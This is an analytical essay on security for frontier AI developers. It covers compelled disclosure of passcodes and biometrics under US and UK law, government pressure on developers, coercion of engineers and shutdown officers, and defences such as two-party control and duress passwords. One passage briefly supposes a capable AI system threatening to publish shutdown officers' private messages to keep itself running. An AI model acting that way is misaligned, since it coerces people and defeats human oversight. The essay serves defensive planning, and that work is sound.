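In *USA v. Payne*, Judge Tallman (2024) traces the last step to older Supreme Court cases that let police make suspects give blood, stand in a line-up or provide a handwriting sample. He also quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who thought the state could sometimes make a defendant surrender the key to a strongbox but not reveal the combination to a wall safe. On this view, police with a warrant could take an engineer's hardware key, but her PIN would have the same protection as a safe's combination.

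The argument applies only to incriminating answers, which greatly limits its use. An engineer whom nobody suspects of a crime usually can't claim that the password to her employer's server would incriminate her. Prosecutors can also give a witness immunity, which stops them from using her answer, or anything it leads to, against her. A court can then order her to answer. Immunity makes the engineer harder to convict, but that doesn't matter to a prosecutor who only wants what is on the server.

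### When the police already know the answer

Handing over documents can be testimony, because it concedes that they exist, that the person has them and that they are genuine. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court made an exception for facts that the government already knows. Tax investigators wanted accountants' papers that they knew taxpayers had passed to their lawyers. The Court called the papers' existence and location a "foregone conclusion" and allowed the demand. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Court refused to apply the exception to a man who had searched his records and produced 13,120 pages, because the government had not known what he would find.

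State courts disagree about whether this exception covers passcodes and, if so, what the police must already know:

| State's highest court | Does the exception let the state demand a passcode? |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts, *Jones* (2019) | Yes, if prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that the suspect knows it |
| Pennsylvania, *Davis* (2019) | No, the exception does not cover passwords |
| New Jersey, *Andrews* (2020) | Yes, if the state already knows that the passcode exists and that the suspect has it |
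| Indiana, *Seo* (2020) | No, unless the state already knows which files are on the phone and that they are the suspect's |
| Illinois, *Sneed* (2023) | Yes, if the state already knows that the suspect has the passcode |
| Utah, *Valdez* (2023) | No, if the suspect would have to tell police the passcode |

Police can often meet the New Jersey test by showing that the phone belongs to the suspect, but rarely the Indiana test, because they usually want to open the phone to find out what is on it.

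One argument in favour of the New Jersey approach is that a passcode is usually a meaningless string of characters, so disclosing it reveals only that the suspect knows it. If the police can already prove that, she tells them nothing new about herself. But police rarely demand a passcode from someone they think doesn't know it, so under this reading the privilege protects very little. In 2021 the US Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey ruling, so a suspect's protection depends partly on where the case is heard.

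### Payne, Brown and the forced thumbprint

Two federal appeals courts reached different results within a year on compelled fingerprint unlocking, which had seemed a simpler question. The first case began in November 2021, when highway patrol officers in California stopped Jeremy Payne, who was on parole, over his car's tinted windows. He told them where his phone was, but then denied owning it and refused to give the passcode. By his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, he was handcuffed in a patrol car when an officer grabbed his thumb and used it to unlock the phone. Videos and a map on the phone led the officers to a house containing fentanyl.

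The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled in April 2024 that unlocking the phone with Payne's thumb was compelled and incriminating but not testimonial. Payne didn't have to think, and Judge Tallman observed that the officer could have used his thumb even if he had been unconscious. Unlocking the phone gave the police access to its contents, but they had to find the evidence themselves. Payne argued that a thumbprint does the same job as a passcode and deserves the same protection. Tallman replied that the legal test is whether an act draws on the contents of someone's mind, even if a different act would have had the same result.

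In January 2025, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for Peter Schwartz in *United States v. Jeffrey Brown* (Millett, 2025). A jury had convicted Schwartz, one of Brown's co-defendants, of assaulting police at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When the FBI arrested Schwartz, an agent asked for his phone's password and tried three that he offered, none of which worked. The agent then got Schwartz to open the phone with his thumb, but later couldn't remember exactly how. The government conceded that Schwartz had not acted voluntarily.

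Judge Millett reasoned that Schwartz, by obeying, had told the FBI that he controlled the phone, knew how to open it and knew which finger unlocked it. She compared this to a lie detector test, in which a racing heart reveals what the person is thinking. An unlocked phone immediately shows that the suspect has access to it, whereas a blood sample reveals nothing about him until a laboratory analyses it.

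Millett considered her ruling consistent with *Payne*, because the Ninth Circuit had said it might have ruled differently if the officer had made Payne choose the finger. If both rulings are right, though, a suspect who obeys an order has more protection than one whose thumb an officer grabs. This is odd, and it gives the police a reason to use force. Millett's point about control also seems to apply to a forced thumbprint, which still links the suspect to the phone. Tallman thought this link was weaker than a suspect's own response to a demand for documents, partly because a phone can store several people's fingerprints.

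The D.C. Circuit sent Schwartz's case back to the trial court to decide which convictions could stand, but a pardon from President Trump ended the proceedings, according to Police1. The Supreme Court had already declined to hear Payne's appeal.

A New York appeals court followed *Brown* in June 2025, in Ogden (2025), in *People v. Manganiello*. Police had told a handcuffed man that their warrant required him to unlock his phone, and he did so with a finger that he chose himself. Judge Ogden distinguished *Payne* on the ground that nobody there had disputed who owned the phone. This is debatable, because Payne had gone on to deny that it was his. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not decide what would happen if police used force. Several federal trial courts have reached the same conclusion as *Payne*, according to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics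 Violate the Fifth Amendment?*

In the United States, a PIN is a better choice than a fingerprint for someone worried about being ordered to unlock a device. A developer that issues hardware keys with a PIN already has this benefit. It would be a weak reason to redesign a login, though, since few thefts of weights are likely to begin with a lawful arrest.

### Key-disclosure notices in the United Kingdom

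British law has no equivalent of the American rule on passwords. Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, in force since 2007, lets officials serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key to encrypted data, and a password counts as a key. Officials usually need a judge's permission. The demand must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security or the detection of crime, and officials must have no other reasonable way to get the data.

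The recipient of a notice can normally hand over the decrypted data and keep the key secret. Officials can insist on the key only in special circumstances. Knowingly disobeying a notice carries up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Some notices must be kept secret, and revealing one carries up to five years in prison.

In *R v S and A* (2008), two defendants argued that these notices forced them to incriminate themselves. The Court of Appeal compared an encryption key to the key to a locked drawer, which exists independently of the suspect. It accepted that knowing the key might itself be incriminating, but thought that a trial judge could exclude the evidence. American courts, by contrast, usually treat a memorised password as part of the contents of someone's mind.

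The authorities made modest use of the power at first, serving 15 notices in the year to March 2009, according to the Chief Surveillance Commissioner's report. Eleven recipients did not comply. Seven of them were charged, and two had been convicted by the time of the report. In 2010 a court sentenced a 19-year-old, Oliver Drage, to 16 weeks' detention for withholding a 50-character password. These figures are too old to show how often officials use the power now, but they show that most recipients did not comply despite the threat of prison.

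A suspect may prefer two years in prison for refusing to a longer sentence for whatever is in the files. An engineer who guards her employer's weights has no such reason to refuse, so she would probably comply sooner. However, if a company and its employees all have the key, the Act normally requires officials to serve the notice on a senior officer of the company rather than on her, unless that would defeat the purpose of the notice.

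### Searches at the border

Employees have less protection when they travel. RAND cites the case of Sidd Bikkannavar, an American engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who flew home from Chile in January 2017. Border officers in Houston pressed him to unlock his phone. He explained that it belonged to his employer and that he had to protect what was on it, but eventually gave them the PIN. They took the phone and returned it about half an hour later.

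US border officers can usually look through a device without a warrant. If a traveller withholds the passcode, they can keep the device for a time and may turn away a foreign visitor, but they can't refuse entry to a citizen. US Customs and Border Protection counted about 47,000 device searches in its 2024 financial year, or roughly one for every 9,000 arriving travellers. British police have a stronger power under terrorism law, which lets them question travellers at ports without suspecting them of anything. In 2017 a court convicted Muhammad Rabbani, director of the campaign group CAGE, of obstructing such a stop by withholding his passwords at Heathrow.

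The American agency's policy is to search only what is stored on the device, with its network connection off. Frontier weights would not fit on a phone, so a search under this policy would be unlikely to reach them. Other countries may have no such policy, and a search could still expose saved passwords or an open session. The engineer's simplest precaution is to travel with an almost empty laptop, leave her hardware key at home and have her access to the weights suspended until she returns. She can then answer every demand honestly without being able to open anything valuable.

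The same precaution would be a mistake for a shutdown officer who is on duty during her trip. If border officers keep her key for a week, she can't use it in an emergency. Her developer should make sure a deputy who isn't travelling can act in her place.

### Company records and the people who keep them

A company has much less protection than an individual suspect, because the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Under the collective-entity doctrine, an employee who keeps a company's records holds them on its behalf, so she generally can't refuse to produce them on the ground that doing so would incriminate her.

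In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, their president and only shareholder. He argued that producing them would in effect be testifying against himself. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. As a partial safeguard, it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally had handed over the records.

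Under the doctrine, courts can compel a written password more easily than a memorised one. If an engineer writes down an emergency password and keeps it in the company's safe, it is probably a company record. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), however, the Supreme Court held that a union official could not be made to say where the union's missing books were, because that would have required him to reveal the contents of his own mind. An engineer who faced prosecution could make the same argument about a memorised password.

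Her argument might protect her but would rarely protect the weights, because a court could order the company to produce them, and the company could reset her password or send someone else. Braswell's companies could not refuse a demand on the ground that their only suitable representative feared prosecution, and a frontier developer has many more people to choose from. A threshold scheme has the same limitation. If three of five employees must act together, the court can order the company to have three of them do so, and can fine it for refusing.

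It is less clear how the doctrine applies to the weights themselves, since the cases concern ledgers, letters and similar records. That uncertainty probably wouldn't help a developer much, because federal criminal subpoenas can demand "data, or other objects" as well as documents. A developer would have better grounds for objecting than self-incrimination. A subpoena must seek something relevant to the case, and a judge can cancel one that is unreasonable or oppressive. A judge might also let experts examine a model on the developer's premises instead of ordering the developer to hand over a copy. A subpoena is a way to get evidence, so a government that wanted a model for its own use would need a different power.

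### State powers over developers

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that cooperation. The law's wording is broad enough to cover a request for model weights or passwords, though it mentions neither. Chinese officials point out that Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect people's rights. A developer would still find it hard to contest a request, because China's courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

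Democratic governments also give orders directly to companies. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to make its customers' encrypted cloud backups accessible, which did not require asking any customer for a password. Apple soon stopped offering its strongest encryption to customers in Britain.

In the United States, the main power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders for national defence. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required frontier developers to share safety test results and describe how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the executive order when he returned to office in 2025.

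The Trump administration then threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to accept the military's terms for using its model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, Copp and Duncan quote a senior defence official who said Hegseth would invoke the Act if Anthropic did not agree, so that the Pentagon could use the company "regardless of if they want to or not".

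Lawyers doubted the Act went so far. In the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator says no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Dodge and others thought Anthropic could object if the government wanted a product Anthropic didn't already make, such as a version of Claude without its safety limits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a court case if neither side gave way.

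The Pentagon seemed to back away from the Defense Production Act a day before the deadline, and in March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Anthropic was considering whether to ask the full court to review the ruling. The Act was due to expire in December 2026, according to Phillips's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026), and experts noted that nobody had tested such powers against frontier models.

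The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic without needing an engineer's PIN. If it had obtained an order under the Act and Anthropic had obeyed, its staff would have logged in with their own hardware keys to carry it out. A second employee would have approved the request, and every authentication check would have worked as designed. A developer that wants to resist such an order needs lawyers and public support, because a stronger login can't help once its management has agreed to comply.

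The court's ruling also bears on shutdown. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A government that depends on a model may therefore see the developer's ability to stop it as a danger. A government may also want to stop a model that the developer would prefer to keep running. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. A shutdown officer could then face a genuine order from her employer and a conflicting one from the state. Verifying her identity doesn't settle which order she should obey, so the developer should get legal advice on such conflicts before an emergency and tell her whom to call.

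## Is compelled disclosure a central threat?

Compelled disclosure means giving up a credential, or using it, under legal order, threat or violence. Legal orders mostly reach a developer through its management, so the worry about individual engineers and shutdown officers is mainly about threats and violence. The case for treating these as a central threat runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a few people hold credentials that can release a model's weights or control its shutdown.
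2. An attacker can find out who they are.
3. Threatening one of them is cheaper than hacking the developer.
4. One person's credential is enough.
5. The theft or sabotage is over before anyone notices.
6. So compelled disclosure is a central threat.

Each of the five premises is plausible, but the conclusion needs all of them. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true of a particular developer, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. A threat can also be real, and terrible for its victim, without deserving much weight in the design of a login. It seems reasonable to call compelled disclosure central if it accounts for a large share of the total risk, or if it calls for defences that the developer wouldn't build anyway.

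### Who holds the credentials

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, urges developers to reduce the number of people who may access the weights. That leaves fewer accounts to phish but makes each remaining person more worth threatening. However, a developer could afford to protect 20 such people at home, which it couldn't do for 2,000.

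Research papers, conference talks and professional networking sites show who works on training and infrastructure. Nevo and colleagues describe how adversaries look for people who have access and some vulnerability, then approach them at conferences, at social venues or online. But a job title doesn't reveal who can currently read the weights, especially where access expires automatically. To find out, an attacker might have to break into the company's network, and he might then be able to continue the attack from there without threatening anyone.

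Shutdown officers are probably easier to identify, since many employees need to know whom to call at any hour. An attacker needs only one name to force a false stop, but he needs every name to prevent a stop, because any deputy he misses can still carry it out.

### The price of a threat

Threats can take very few resources. Nevo and colleagues point out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, or threaten their friends and family. A more patient attacker can create leverage by persuading an employee to do something slightly improper, such as copying a supposedly unimportant file, and then threatening to report her unless she does more. He can lie throughout about who he is and what he wants.

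But hacking is often cheap too. SpyCloud's price for an ordinary stolen login was about $700, and a hacker in another country can try a thousand accounts at little personal risk. Someone who threatens an engineer has to contact her, and she may refuse and alert the police and her employer. A frontier developer's logins should be harder to buy than most, but states can spread the cost of hacking over many targets. Nevo and colleagues note that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less for one more attack than it would to develop that attack from scratch.

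The claim that compelled disclosure is a central threat is most convincing when a government has power over an engineer's relatives. It can arrest her brother without sending anyone to the country where she works, and she may have nobody to turn to. Nevo and colleagues cite an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families.

Force is often an inefficient way to prevent a shutdown. Someone who wants to keep a system running must control every officer for as long as the emergency lasts, whereas cutting the control system's network connection might block them all at once. The capable AI system that Colgan and colleagues worry about might make threats more easily than a human attacker could, because it could threaten to publish an officer's private messages without being near her.

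### When one person is enough

A coerced engineer is more useful to an attacker than her stolen credentials. She can enter her PIN, touch her key, use an approved laptop and give a believable reason for her request. All the authentication factors then fail together, because each correctly confirms that she is present.

Two-party control is the main obstacle for an attacker who coerces an employee to get at the weights. A colleague also has to approve the access, so the attacker must deceive or threaten a second person. The employee may be able to deceive the colleague for him, since she knows what a normal request looks like, but the colleague may notice that she sounds frightened. Coercing one employee may be enough at a developer that has no two-party control, or that has an emergency account that skips it.

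For shutdown controls, the threat from coercion depends on what the attacker wants. If any one of five officers can stop the system, an attacker can cause a false stop by coercing one of them, but must keep all five from acting to prevent a genuine stop. This is another reason to let one person stop a system and require two to restart it, because a coerced officer could then cause an outage but couldn't restart a dangerous model alone.

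### How long the attacker needs

Copying 2 terabytes at 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours. During that time, an attacker holding an engineer hostage would have to keep her logged in, renew her access and explain her absence from work.

Armed raiders at a data centre would have even less time. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues borrows US government rules that require guards to respond to an intrusion alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores sensitive material. In five minutes, raiders could send out less than 4 gigabytes at that speed, about 0.2 per cent of the file. If they carried out the drives instead, the developer would be relying on encryption.

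Covert extortion gets around much of this. An employee whose family is under threat can keep working as usual for months until she has a legitimate reason to handle the weights. She never goes missing, and she can learn what sets off an alarm. Limits on outbound data still apply to her, though they work less well against a patient thief.

The premise is much stronger for shutdown. A signed stop order is tiny and takes effect in seconds, so a coerced officer can cause an outage before anyone can intervene. An attacker who wants to prevent a stop doesn't need secrecy either. He only has to delay the officers until the system has done what he wanted, and it may not matter to him if everyone finds out an hour later.

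### RAND's feasibility scores

Nevo and colleagues list extortion as one of 38 routes to model weights. With help from experts, they scored how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed by each route. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Route | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | State, ordinary operation | State, top priority |
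|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are for attacks on an ordinary technology company with SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker a useful step closer to the weights. A crime group's score of 4 for extortion therefore does not mean that it has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of stealing a frontier model. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, which may explain why amateurs score only 1 for extortion even though making a threat takes so little skill.

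Extortion never scores higher than deceiving staff for any type of attacker, and the two tie only for a state's top-priority operations. This is decent evidence against the claim that force is the easiest way in. But the scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about routes that depend on people or physical access. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats.

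Extortion and bribery have identical scores, and the defences against them largely overlap. Two-party control, monitoring and limits on outbound data work the same way whether an engineer helps a thief for money or out of fear. A developer that takes insider threats seriously has therefore already built most of what it needs against coercion. This counts against calling coercion a central threat under the second half of the test.

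### Known cases of force

On the day of Myanmar's military coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Nevo and colleagues classify this as a military takeover rather than extortion. The soldiers were acting in their own country, where the staff could not call the police for help. The case is more relevant to shutdown controls than to model weights, because soldiers who control a building can decide which machines stay on without a password. If a foreign army tried this at an American developer's data centre, it would be starting something close to a war.

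Ordinary criminals have also attacked data centres. Nevo and colleagues mention a raid in Chicago, reported in 2007, in which attackers incapacitated a guard and stole servers worth thousands of dollars. It was the site's fourth break-in within two years. The thieves took hardware they could sell, and there is no sign they wanted the data.

Anthropic lists "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among the threats to model weights. It classes this as a physical attack, along with stealing devices from offices and planting surveillance equipment there. Physical attacks are one of six categories, and others cover threats such as malware on laptops and compromised suppliers. The entry shows that Anthropic takes coercion seriously enough to plan for it, but the list doesn't rank the threats.

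In none of these cases did anyone force an employee of an AI developer to hand over frontier weights or misuse a shutdown control. The best evidence that criminals will use violence to get a digital credential comes from cryptocurrency.

### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices that protect cryptocurrency keys. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency before police freed him. Security engineer Jameson Lopp's public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders includes several dozen from 2025.

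Security engineers call these "wrench attacks", after a cartoon in which someone plans to beat a password out of its owner instead of breaking the encryption. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu et al., 2024) draws on interviews, news articles and online forums. It concludes that victims under-report the attacks because they fear becoming targets again, and that people with advanced security experience were not immune. Technical skill therefore may not protect an AI engineer.

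The assumptions behind treating compelled disclosure as a central threat hold unusually well for cryptocurrency. One person often controls the whole sum and may have boasted about it online. A list of 24 words can be enough to recover the key, and a thief who has them can move the money within minutes. No bank can reverse the transfer, and the thief can sell the cryptocurrency.

Model weights are much less convenient to steal by force. Two terabytes is roughly 13 billion times as much data as 24 words, and the engineer doesn't own the file or control it alone. Her employer monitors the systems that hold it. After the theft, the attacker still needs either expensive hardware to run the model or a buyer who has it. A kidnapper who wants money would probably do better to demand a ransom from her or her employer.

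A shutdown credential is more like a cryptocurrency key, because one short signed message can do the damage. But a false shutdown doesn't pay the attacker directly, and the developer can usually reverse it. The attacker would need another motive, such as extorting the company, betting on its share price or disabling a rival's service.

### Base rates and under-reporting

Most breaches start in more ordinary ways than coercion. Verizon found that 31 per cent began with software vulnerabilities and 13 per cent with abused credentials, though neither figure measures how many employees gave up a credential under threat.

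Successful covert coercion would rarely appear in such statistics. The victim may stay silent because she fears for her family or because she may have committed a crime by complying. Investigators who find her credentials in the logs could easily conclude that she acted willingly or that somebody stole them. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

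Coercion could be a leading cause of breaches in general only if it were extremely under-reported. Suppose investigators identified coercion in one breach in 1,000 and missed 19 cases out of 20. The true share would be about 2 per cent, still far below the share for abused credentials. States also conceal their hacking, so counting the concealed cases wouldn't necessarily raise coercion's share of the total.

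A better argument for treating compelled disclosure as a central threat is that its share of the total risk could rise as other defences improve. If a developer faces a 5 per cent yearly risk of theft by hacking and a 0.5 per cent risk of theft by coercion, coercion makes up about a tenth of the total. If better security cuts the hacking risk to 0.5 per cent, coercion makes up half. Some attackers might also turn from hacking to threats, which would raise the risk to employees in absolute terms.

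Coercion probably isn't a central threat to weights at a developer that still has ordinary weaknesses in its software, help desk and session handling. It could become one for a developer approaching SL5, whose likely attackers include governments with power over employees' families. For shutdown, the main worry is an attacker who keeps officers from acting. Spreading officers out helps against this, and the developer needs to do it anyway in case of illness, travel and lost keys.

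### How each factor yields to force

Authentication factors differ in how much help an attacker needs from their owner.

| Factor | What an attacker can do by force | What the holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Password or PIN | Make her say it, then use it without her | Refuse, lie or give a false version that raises an alarm |
| Hardware key | Take it | Withhold the PIN, if the key needs one |
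| Fingerprint or face | Press her finger on the reader or hold the camera up to her | Very little |
| Complete login on her own computer | Make her pass every check for him | Try to warn a colleague |

A fingerprint is the weakest of these against direct force, because someone else can press the finger to the reader, as in the *Payne* case. A PIN requires the cooperation of a conscious person, who can refuse but might be hurt for it. A developer shouldn't design a system that relies on employees to resist torture.

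The differences between passwords, hardware keys and biometrics matter less when an attacker forces an officer to log in herself, and they hardly matter when he wants to prevent a shutdown. He can stop her from ordering one by taking her key and phone or locking her in a room, without learning any secret. A better password would not help her, but an officer in another city could still give the order.

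### Duress passwords

A duress password, also called a panic password, appears to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. An engineer under threat could type it instead of her real one. This works only if the attacker can't tell the two passwords apart, and it is safest to assume he knows the system has this feature.

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) examines how panic password schemes fare against attackers who know how they work. In the simplest scheme, each user has one normal password and one panic password. An attacker can demand both and enter one at random, with an even chance of using the real one.

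One of their alternatives uses a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words count as a panic password, and the system rejects anything else as a mistake. The victim can then invent as many convincing passwords as the attacker demands without revealing the real one. If there were only two valid passwords, the attacker could demand both, but here there are far too many to demand them all.

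The developer still has to decide what the system does after the alarm. For weights, it could appear to start a normal transfer, send worthless data slowly and call for help. An attacker who knows what the model can do might test the file and discover that it is fake while he is still holding the engineer. She may be safer if every large transfer is slow, because a delay then wouldn't reveal the alarm.

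For shutdown, the right response depends on the order:

- **A forced stop.** The system should normally stop and raise the alarm, because a false stop is usually reversible and a pretended one might put the officer in danger.
- **A forced restart.** The system should stay off, show a plausible reason for the delay and alert the other officers.
- **A forced "all clear".** The system should treat a duress password as a reason to suspect an emergency, and the other officers should consider stopping it themselves.

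Officers would need to practise using their duress passwords, because someone who has never used one may forget it when terrified. Practice will also produce false alarms, and if the security team gets used to ignoring them, the password becomes useless and may give the officer false confidence. A developer that already has a staffed control room could probably run such a system at modest cost. However, a duress password does not help against covert extortion, in which the victim is too frightened to raise an alarm.

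### A secret that its owner can't recite

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) tried to create a password that people could use but couldn't reveal. They relied on implicit learning, in which people get better at a pattern without consciously knowing it, much as they can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

Participants played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and they pressed the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. The game secretly repeated a sequence of 30 key presses many times among other material. To log in later, a participant played again, with the trained sequence mixed in among unfamiliar ones. The system accepted anyone who did measurably better on the trained sequence.

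Each sequence used every possible move from one key to a different key exactly once, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 moves. The number of such sequences, ignoring where each one starts, is:

6⁴ × 24⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹

There are about as many possible sequences as there are passwords of eight random lowercase letters, so the scheme needs a limit on tries. In online experiments, participants still did better on their own sequence after as long as two weeks, but they couldn't reconstruct it. The study gives reasonable evidence that people can learn a secret without being able to recite it. Nobody threatened the volunteers, though, and fear might well change how they played.

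The scheme stops an attacker from learning the secret and using it without the victim. He could still make her play the game, unless she had to play it in a guarded place where somebody would notice she was under threat. The scheme might suit the entrance to a room that holds weights, if employees would tolerate several minutes of play each time they went in. A login that takes minutes and depends on steady hands would be a poor choice for a shutdown officer in an emergency.

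### Taking away the power to comply

A more dependable defence is to make sure that no threatened person can give the attacker what he wants. Two-party control does this for weights, and it works better if the two people are in different places. An attacker can threaten two colleagues at once if they are in the same room, but if they are in different cities he needs two teams acting at the same time, and a mistake by either could expose both.

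Separation is weaker against covert extortion, because someone can threaten two families by telephone. Thiergart and colleagues quote NIST's suggestion that organisations rotate the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. Rotation should also help against extortion, since an attacker who has spent months gaining power over one engineer can't be sure who will have to approve that engineer's request. But it also means that more people need training and vetting, and each of them is another possible target.

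A compulsory delay helps against hostage-taking. If a request to export the weights triggers a notice to several people and takes effect only after 24 hours, a kidnapper has to hide an engineer's disappearance for a day. The delay does little against extortion, since the blackmailer can wait. A developer could reasonably delay a restart in the same way, but delaying a shutdown would help an attacker who wants to keep the model running.

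Publicity also matters. A bank with a time-locked safe wants robbers to know that the staff can't open it, because a robber who doesn't know may hurt someone before finding out. A developer could likewise announce, without naming the people involved or describing the alarms, that no employee acting alone can export weights. Some attackers won't believe it, so employees with sensitive access may still need help securing their homes and removing their addresses from public websites.

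A developer can't take away every shutdown officer's power, because somebody has to be able to stop the system. It can instead have the system stop when no officer responds. OpenAI is developing a rule like this, which ends an internal test if nobody responds to an alert. Under such a rule, kidnapping the officers would stop the test instead of keeping it running.

Blackmail often works because the victim expects her employer to dismiss or sue her if she confesses. A developer could reduce that fear by promising to protect employees who promptly report a threat and let them keep their jobs, even if the threat began with their own small mistake. Some employees might abuse the promise to excuse misconduct, but that risk seems worth taking to hear about an extortion attempt in its first week rather than after the weights have been stolen.

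### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Engineers can also disclose what they know without logging in to anything. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Some of these can be conveyed in a few sentences, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

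Compulsion works much better against secrets that an employee carries in her head. One knowledgeable employee may be enough, and limits on outbound data don't apply to what she says. The attacker doesn't need her key, PIN or a second person's approval. If he lets her go and she keeps quiet, her employer may never find out.

Stolen algorithmic insights can do a lot of damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. Stolen insights can also improve every later model the thief trains, while stolen weights provide only one model.

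Stolen weights work as soon as the thief has the hardware to run them, but a description of a training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it. A thief without those could sell the description to someone who has them. A frightened person describing the method may also leave out a detail or get it wrong, and the attacker might need months of expensive experiments to discover the error.

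Attackers also have alternatives to force. The experts at the workshop rated human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction and extortion, as the most serious kind of threat. They were especially concerned about employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversations and conference talks. An attacker who poses as a friendly researcher or a recruiter may get the same information as a kidnapper without committing an obvious crime, and the employee may not realise they have disclosed anything.

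Authentication can't protect what somebody already knows, so the main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows and therefore how much an attacker could get from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend informal need-to-know rules at lower security levels and much stricter separation at higher ones. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Such rules would also keep researchers from combining ideas across projects, which is often how they make progress.
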